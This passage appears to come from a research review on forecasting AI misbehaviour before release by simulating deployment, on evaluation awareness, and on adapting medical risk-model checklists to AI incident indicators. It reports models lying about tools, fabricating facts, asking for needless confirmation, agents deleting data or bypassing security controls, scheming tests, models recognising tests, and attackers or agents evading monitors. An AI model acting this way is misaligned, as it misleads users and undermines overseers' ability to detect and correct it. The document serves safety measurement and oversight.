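1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
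2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, count the replies it flags, and freeze the resulting rate as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

Using the same grader for both counts keeps the comparison fair, but a forecast can match the real rate of flags even if the grader often mistakes harmless replies for harmful ones. The simulation also covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

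Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

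The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

A forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests comparing a developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model. Williams and colleagues used two other baselines: a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and a no-change baseline, which assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model.

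### Predicting the direction of change

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The difficult prompts cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

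For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation's predictions were right eight times and those from the prompts nine times, barely better than chance. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will turn out to be large, so the 12 out of 13 result overstates how reliable any one prediction is.

The difference between the two methods is also based on few cases. The simulation was right and the prompts wrong in five of the 13 comparisons, and never the reverse. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Only four of the 13 comparisons come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts, and the simulation got all four right while the prompts got two.

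The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall from 56 to 38 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

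These figures make the forecasts look better than they are. Real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well with them. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change baseline, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

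The preregistered comparison used the log score, averaged over categories, with Jeffreys estimates to keep forecasts based on zero cases above zero. The simulation scored better than the no-change baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If each category's difference were equally likely to favour either method, an average at least as favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time, so the data don't support the hypothesis that the simulation beats assuming no change.

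These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two forecasts are impressive, because the simulation predicted a threefold rise and a fall of about half. The last two are bad. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking, which means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, would nearly disappear. It became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Sampling error can't explain this, because the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to about three cases in roughly 200,000 replies, and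 three cases are compatible with a rate of at most 4.4 per 100,000.

The overall result depends on individual categories. The log score penalises a given proportional error more heavily when the behaviour is common, so the error on fabricated facts hurt the simulation's score more than the error on calculator hacking. The simulation would have beaten the no-change baseline on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by two and a half times as much if lying about tools were excluded. The researchers had also registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change baseline look worse than it was. They corrected this mistake after seeing the outcomes.

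The simulation came closer to the real rate than the baseline did in eight of the 11 categories where that rate changed by at least 1.5. A useful forecast should beat the baseline here, but the baseline assumes no change, so it is bound to do badly on categories chosen because their rates changed.

The direction of the errors also matters because, as Chan notes, underestimating a danger may be worse than overestimating it. The GPT-5.4 forecast was off by more than a factor of two in five categories, and too low in all five.

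To turn failure rates on the difficult prompts into forecasts of real rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the failure rate on the prompts to the logarithm of the real rate. Each line had two parameters and only three data points, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so even very informative prompts could have produced poor forecasts. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The simulation did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average score. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, since they had also corrected an error in these estimates after seeing the outcomes.

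### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the new model's users have different conversations from the old model's, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations once these were available. If $F$ is the original forecast, $S$ is the rate in this second simulation and $R$ is the real rate,

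$$\ln\frac{F}{R}=\ln\frac{F}{S}+\ln\frac{S}{R}$$

The first term on the right measures the effect of the different conversations, and the second measures how unrealistic the simulation is. The two can cancel. If $F$ is 10, $S$ is 20 and $R$ is 10, the forecast is exactly right even though each part is wrong by a factor of two.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies were generated with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can fix their software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

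The real rate also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each release with how much rates changed from one release to the next. For the median category, the variation within a release was larger, though the biggest changes came between releases. Part of the variation came from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions for the model. A forecast therefore applies to a particular period, in this case the second and third weeks after release. The researchers had used conversations from a long stretch of GPT-5.2's use, and now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

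Improving the simulation has made past forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in April, included forecasts and warned that they were sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released in July, said the simulation had since changed too much to compare those forecasts fairly with real use. The April report put harassment at about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. The July report put it at 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference between the two models in that category, so most of the drop probably came from the new way of measuring. OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping a copy of the old simulation and grader.

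Before release, a developer can simulate the old model on its own conversations and compare the simulated rates with the known ones. In the July report, the median error in this check was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also now forecasts the change between two simulated models instead of relying on the new model's rate alone, so errors that affect both models equally cancel out.

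OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 to test whether each change was real, and did not correct for the number of categories. If none of ten categories had changed, such a test would flag up to one on average by chance. OpenAI's July report found two significant changes in disallowed content, a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad responses on mental health.

### Forecasts from public conversations

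Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time.

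*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. This is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the original chats came from models that never did this.

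The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few near-zero counts may account for much of that figure, because the average error for all misalignment categories was only 3.6. But it is unsurprising that the forecasts were weak here, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

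Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a reply can sound confident even when the reasoning contains doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything misaligned in their replies to WildChat messages. For 11 of these models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency in models that also affects their behavior when the stakes are high. It could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as overconfidence, in which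 case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

### Models that recognise a test

Test scores may fail to predict behaviour in use because a model can often tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies when it takes a conversation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, the test will show one failure in 100,000 replies, a hundredth of the real rate. A larger test would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

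Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, looked for statements in the model's reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, and looked for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
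| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The first row shows that traditional tests are easy to recognise, often from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. (Most of the real conversations mistaken for tests seemed to come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.) The row doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 was thinking about being tested while it worked. The other two rows come closer to showing this, but they include only suspicions that the model puts into words.

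The rate also varies widely between tests. The 27% comes from pooling 15 tests for scheming, meaning secretly working against the developer. One test, about sabotaging safety research, made up more than half of the samples and had a rate of 44%, while eight others had a rate of zero. A developer therefore can't use a single factor to correct all its test results for evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness changes what a warning sign measures. A low failure rate might reflect good behaviour in one AI model and test recognition in another, so a risk model's coefficient estimated on older AI models may not apply to a newer one that is better at spotting tests.

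### Simulating coding agents

The coding team could replay its 1,200 transcripts with a new version of its agent, but the new version would run commands that the old one never did. Letting an untested agent delete files or send data on live systems could cause the harm that the team wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each command. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

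There is some evidence that such forecasts work. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol's use inside OpenAI predicted that it would take severe actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission or getting around security controls, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports increases of similar size in real internal use.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio is 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70 if the flags are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

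Evaluation awareness is a more serious concern. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but Astra may have had suspicions it didn't voice. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's comparison, in which the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

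Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested Astra in six artificial scenarios. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo also had little time for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A smaller developer would also struggle to simulate enough tasks. The coding team would need about 7,700 independent transcripts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 1.5%.

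### Failures too rare to simulate

The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. But the researchers showed this after release, and for only one fairly common behaviour.

After GPT-5.4's release, researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that no new kind was more common than about one reply in 35,000. At that rate, they would expect 20 cases, with about a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The conclusion depends on their assumption that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

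OpenAI says the forecasts can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Extreme-value methods and importance sampling might extend that range, but only for failures that conversations with the old model can provoke. If the new model can control a tool that the old one lacked, those conversations may contain no requests that would lead the new model to misuse it.

Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, and by the rule of three, a developer would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In one billion real conversations, the failure would happen about 100 times.

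## Applying the medical checklist to AI risk indicators

Medical researchers have turned much of what they know about unreliable risk models into two checklists, one for judging a model and one for reporting it. Both were written for healthcare, but most of their questions also make sense for a score that predicts AI incidents.

### PROBAST+AI and TRIPOD+AI

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide 34 questions for appraising a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Sixteen are about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it. They cover four domains:

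- Participants and data sources: do the cases come from a suitable source, and do they represent the population of interest?
- Predictors: did researchers measure them in the same way for every case, without knowing the outcome, and will they be available when someone uses the model?
- Outcome: did researchers define it properly and assess it in the same way for every case, without knowing the predictors?
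- Analysis: was the sample large enough, did researchers deal with overfitting, and did they keep test data out of training?

An assessor rates each domain as low, high or unclear concern. One "no" answer doesn't automatically make a domain high concern, because the assessor judges how much the flaw matters. For the first three domains, the assessor also rates applicability, which is whether the cases, predictors and outcome match the intended use.

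Moons and colleagues separate development from evaluation because a model can be built badly but tested fairly, or the reverse. They also distinguish bias from imprecision. A test with only five events may be unbiased and still leave the AUC almost unknown.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study should report, including the number of events in each analysis, the choice of candidate predictors and the full model. A study could report every item and still describe a useless model, but if it leaves items out, an assessor will have to answer many PROBAST+AI questions with "no information".

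*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a review that was updated until 2022. Its final version covers 381 new models and 225 external validations of existing ones. Using the 2019 version of PROBAST, the reviewers rated 545 of these 606 at high risk of bias, as noted earlier, 32 as unclear and only 29 at low risk. The most common reasons for a high-risk rating were inadequate sample size (408 models) and poor or incomplete evaluation (338). Sample size was a common problem even though the median development dataset had 74 events, six times as many as the coding team has.

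A model with a high risk of bias probably performs worse than reported, although the rating doesn't prove that its predictions are wrong. Outsiders often couldn't check the reported performance, because only 80 of the 381 new models came with a complete equation.

### A classifier trained on incident reports

Suppose a regulator wants to predict which new AI products will cause an incident in their first year. It builds a text classifier from 1,600 records in a public incident database and 1,600 launch announcements for products with no recorded incident. The classifier achieves an AUC of 0.97 on a random fifth of the texts, held back for testing.

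| Domain | Concern | Main reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | High | Media attention affects which failures appear, and a product with no record may still have done harm | Follow every new product, or a random sample, from launch |
| Predictors | High | Incident records date from after the harm, and announcements from before it | Use the same documents for every product, all from before launch |
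| Outcome | High | The label shows whether an editor filed a record, with no fixed time limit | Define an incident in advance and check every product in the same way for a year |
| Analysis | High | Near-identical incidents can fall on both sides of the split, and equal class sizes inflate the risks | Test on later products at the real base rate, and report calibration |

The predictors are the worst problem. Incident records contain words such as "lawsuit" and "victim" that rarely appear in launch announcements. The classifier can reach its high AUC by recognising descriptions of harm, and it would then give almost any planned product a low predicted risk.

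*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure in a deep-learning model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. Its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures with non-fractures from similar patients, and to 0.52 when they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model. The regulator could run a comparable check by finding the launch announcements of the products in its incident records and retraining the classifier on them. An AUC near 0.5 would mean the classifier had learned nothing useful about risk.

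Repairing the classifier would mean starting a new study. If 1% of products have an incident in their first year, the regulator would have to follow about 10,000 products to get the 100 events usually recommended for validation. The existing classifier is closer to being useful for picking out probable incidents from a stream of news, though it would need ordinary AI news as negative examples.

### A risk score built from red-team successes

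Suppose the coding agent developer's red team tries 400 times to get the agent to run a forbidden command and succeeds 60 times. The developer fits a logistic regression with 12 predictors, tests it on a random split, and plans to use it on customers' sessions.

| Domain | Concern | Main reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data sources | High | Every case is an attack, and testers repeated the ideas that worked | Follow a fixed plan of attacks, log every attempt and add a random sample of customers' sessions |
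| Predictors | High | Testers stop when an attack works, so session length partly measures the outcome | Measure every predictor after ten commands, leaving out attempts that have already succeeded |
| Outcome | Low | Testers knew the predictors when they recorded a success, but the log shows whether the command ran | None needed for predicting attacks |
| Analysis | High | There are too few successes for 12 parameters, and versions of one attack fall on both sides of the split | Use at most four parameters and hold out whole attack ideas |

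The outcome domain gets a "no" because the testers knew the predictors when they judged the outcome. This matters little here, since the outcome requires almost no judgement. The score has a high applicability concern for ordinary sessions because failures under attack may not share the warning signs of routine misbehaviour. The concern would be much lower if the developer only wanted to rank new attacks of the same kind.

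This score is easier to fix than the regulator's classifier because the developer can order more attempts. If the predictors explain 15% of the maximum explainable variation, a model with 12 parameters needs about 1,200 attempts, 180 of them successful. Real misbehaviour is harder to collect, since a random audit of 1,200 customers' sessions might find only a dozen events. The developer could use those events to correct the intercept and test the AUC.

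### When a patch makes a correct warning look false

None of the 34 questions deals directly with what happens after someone acts on a prediction. An AI developer who finds a failure usually patches it, and the patch can make the warning look wrong.

In the coding team's audit, misbehaviour occurred in six of the 200 transcripts with an edited test file and six of the other 1,000. Suppose the developer adds a check that prevents five of the six events in the first group. If nothing else changes, the next month has one event among the 200 and six among the 1,000. The old score predicts 12 events, but only seven happen. The AUC for an edited test file falls from 0.67 to 0.49, slightly worse than chance, even though this sign helped the developer find a real problem.

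Doctors face the same difficulty when they treat patients a model identifies as high-risk. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) simulated models that predict what would happen without treatment. In the main scenario, half of the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome, and high-risk patients were more likely to receive it. Ignoring the treatment made the model seem to overestimate risk and to rank patients less accurately than it did.

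They tested two remedies. Leaving out treated patients works if doctors chose them at random, but otherwise it removes mostly high-risk people. The other remedy also leaves them out, but gives each untreated patient a weight of

$$w=\frac{1}{1-e}$$

where $e$ is the estimated probability that a patient with those characteristics would receive treatment. An untreated patient with an 80% chance of treatment counts as five people. This corrects the bias if the researchers have measured everything that strongly affects both treatment and outcome, and if every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated.

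A patch usually breaks that last condition because it reaches every user at once. The developer could switch the new check on for a random half of sessions and count each unprotected session twice, but would then be knowingly exposing customers to harm. A better option is to keep running the unpatched version in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything. The developer should also record the date and scope of every patch, much as Collins and colleagues ask medical researchers to report treatments.

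A predictor can stay accurate and still cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes medical models that, once deployed, still rank patients accurately even though decisions based on them leave patients worse off. It also finds that worse discrimination, meaning less accurate ranking, can be a sign that patients benefited. Suppose a developer moves customers with high risk scores to a cheaper agent, which misbehaves more often. The score will look accurate partly because moving those customers caused some of the misbehavior it predicted.

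### Users and attackers adapt

An attacker who learns that a monitor flags long role-play prompts can write short ones, whereas a tumour doesn't change because a hospital publishes a risk score. Suppose 80% of attacks and 5% of ordinary requests use role-play, which gives an odds ratio of 76. If attackers then cut their use of role-play to 5% of attacks, the odds ratio falls to 1 and role-play no longer helps distinguish attacks from ordinary requests.

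A falling AUC can therefore mean that a patch worked or that attackers got around the monitor. The developer can tell these apart by auditing a random sample, because a successful patch reduces the total number of events and evasion does not. The sample needs to be large, because even if the true rate hadn't changed, two monthly counts would differ by at least as much as 12 and 7 do about a third of the time.

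Ordinary users adapt too, by rewording requests that the model refuses. If a developer trains the agent to avoid a monitor's flags, the agent could learn to do so while still misbehaving. Medical prediction has no good method for handling these changes, because its simplest updating methods correct the size of the predicted risks but not their ranking. A developer can at least keep some warning signs secret and leave one monitor out of training.

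### Updating a score when the model changes

Medical models also go out of date, though usually over years instead of months. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but actual deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

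If the ranking holds and only the overall risk has changed, re-estimating the intercept may be enough. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tried this in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, using a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They updated it every quarter for six years, using only the latest quarter's data, and tested each version on the next quarter.

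| Quarterly update | Parameters re-estimated | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

An average quarter had about 60 deaths, or four for each of the 15 parameters. Refitting the whole model on so few events made the predictions far too extreme. When each update used two years of new data, the calibration slope for the whole-model refit rose to 0.57. No method raised the AUC much above 0.60, so updating couldn't make up for weak predictors.

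No single updating method is best. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* concludes from earlier studies that the choice depends partly on the amount of new data and the event rate. Researchers can also update a model only when monitoring shows a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney-injury model that researchers updated this way. Over six years they retrained it once and recalibrated it twice, and got better calibration than by retraining it every year.

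With about 12 events a month, the coding team could reasonably update only the intercept. Suppose a new agent misbehaves in six of 1,200 transcripts when the old score predicted 12. The team would add $\ln(6/12)=-0.69$ to the intercept, which roughly halves every risk. But six events are compatible with an expected number from 2.2 to 13.1, which includes the predicted 12, so the true rate may not have changed.

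*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should find out why predictions are wrong before adjusting them. For example, a cancer model from hospital A may do badly at hospital B because the two grade tissue samples differently. If hospital B is about to adopt A's grading method, recalibrating the model to B's current grades would make its predictions wrong after the change.

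The coding team has a similar choice. If the new agent really behaves better, lowering the intercept is right. If new auditors are more lenient, the team should correct the labels instead. If the agent has become better at concealing misbehaviour, lowering the intercept would lead the team to officially report low risk because it had failed to detect the misbehaviour. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a full investigation isn't always practical, but think that even a partial explanation helps.

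### Rerunning a single incident

AI researchers have one major advantage over doctors. They can copy an AI system and run it again from the same starting point, which lets them learn a lot from a single incident.

Suppose the coding agent deletes a customer's records. The developer restores the conversation, the code and a copy of the database, and runs the agent 200 times from just before the deletion. It deletes the records in 30 of those runs. The developer then removes one ambiguous sentence from the customer's instructions, and the agent deletes the records in only two of 200 runs. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the sentence was an important cause in this situation. But all 400 runs come from one incident, so they don't show how often customers write such sentences. The developer would have to search ordinary sessions to find out.

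Experiments like this can be cheap. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, then edits the prompt and samples new replies to see which edits change how often the behaviour occurs. A complete investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about \$1 to \$2. Many of the causes were hard to predict even from the model's written reasoning, so reading the transcript of an incident may not be enough to explain it.

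Reruns depend on good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. The developer also needs the exact model, which it can lose if it rents the model from another company that later withdraws it. And a rerun may not match the original if the agent notices it is being tested.

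Outside investigators usually have less access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a regulator without access to the model can use a substitute to show that harmful behaviour is systematic, but can't independently tell whether the cause lies in the model or its inputs. The paper also recommends considering whether a harmful output occurred without an attack or malfunction.

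### Collecting near misses

Near misses give developers more events to learn from. Suppose a developer records four harms and 120 near misses in one year, then changes the agent's permissions and records two harms and 60 near misses the next year. If the change made no difference, the six harms would still split at least this unevenly between the two years 69% of the time. The fall in near misses is far too large to be chance, provided that the near misses were independent and that use and reporting stayed the same.

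That doesn't prove that the risk of harm fell by half. The new permissions may have prevented only the mistakes engineers were already catching. A developer can check this by comparing the causes of near misses with those of harms. As with incident databases, the count of near misses also depends on how willing people are to report them.

Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, unlike more mature high-risk industries. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A system that relied only on monitors to collect near misses would probably overlook many of them.

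People are more likely to report mistakes if they don't expect punishment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports for the US aviation regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) also concludes from aviation that reporting should be separate from legal liability and that investigators should be independent of both companies and regulators. Otherwise, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Some governments may already be moving this way, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries partly by whether they explicitly cover near misses.

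### A watch list instead of a fitted score

With only a handful of incidents, the coding team can write a short watch list instead of estimating coefficients. Each item should come from an investigated incident or near miss, with a stated reason for expecting it to matter. Before collecting new data, the team should:

1. Define each item exactly, including any cut-off.
2. Measure how often the items occur in ordinary transcripts.
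3. State which new incidents will count, and when the test will end.
4. Publish the list, or store a dated copy where nobody can change it.

Suppose three items together flag 15% of ordinary transcripts, or 180 a month. If the list had no predictive value, it would have only about a 1 in 450 chance of flagging at least four of the next five incidents. Flagging four of the five would therefore be good evidence that the list works better than chance. But the list could still catch anywhere from 28% to 99.5% of incidents overall, and the result wouldn't give a reliable probability of misbehaviour for any transcript.

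The new incidents must come from a source that doesn't depend on the list, such as customer complaints or a random audit. If auditors read only flagged transcripts, they will find only flagged incidents. The team should test the list as a whole, because picking the best item afterwards would bring back the problem of chance matches. The team should also review the list whenever it patches or replaces the agent, and start a new test if it changes an item.

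A watch list covers only dangers somebody has already thought of, so the team should keep spending part of its audit time on randomly drawn transcripts, where it may find misbehaviour that isn't on the list.
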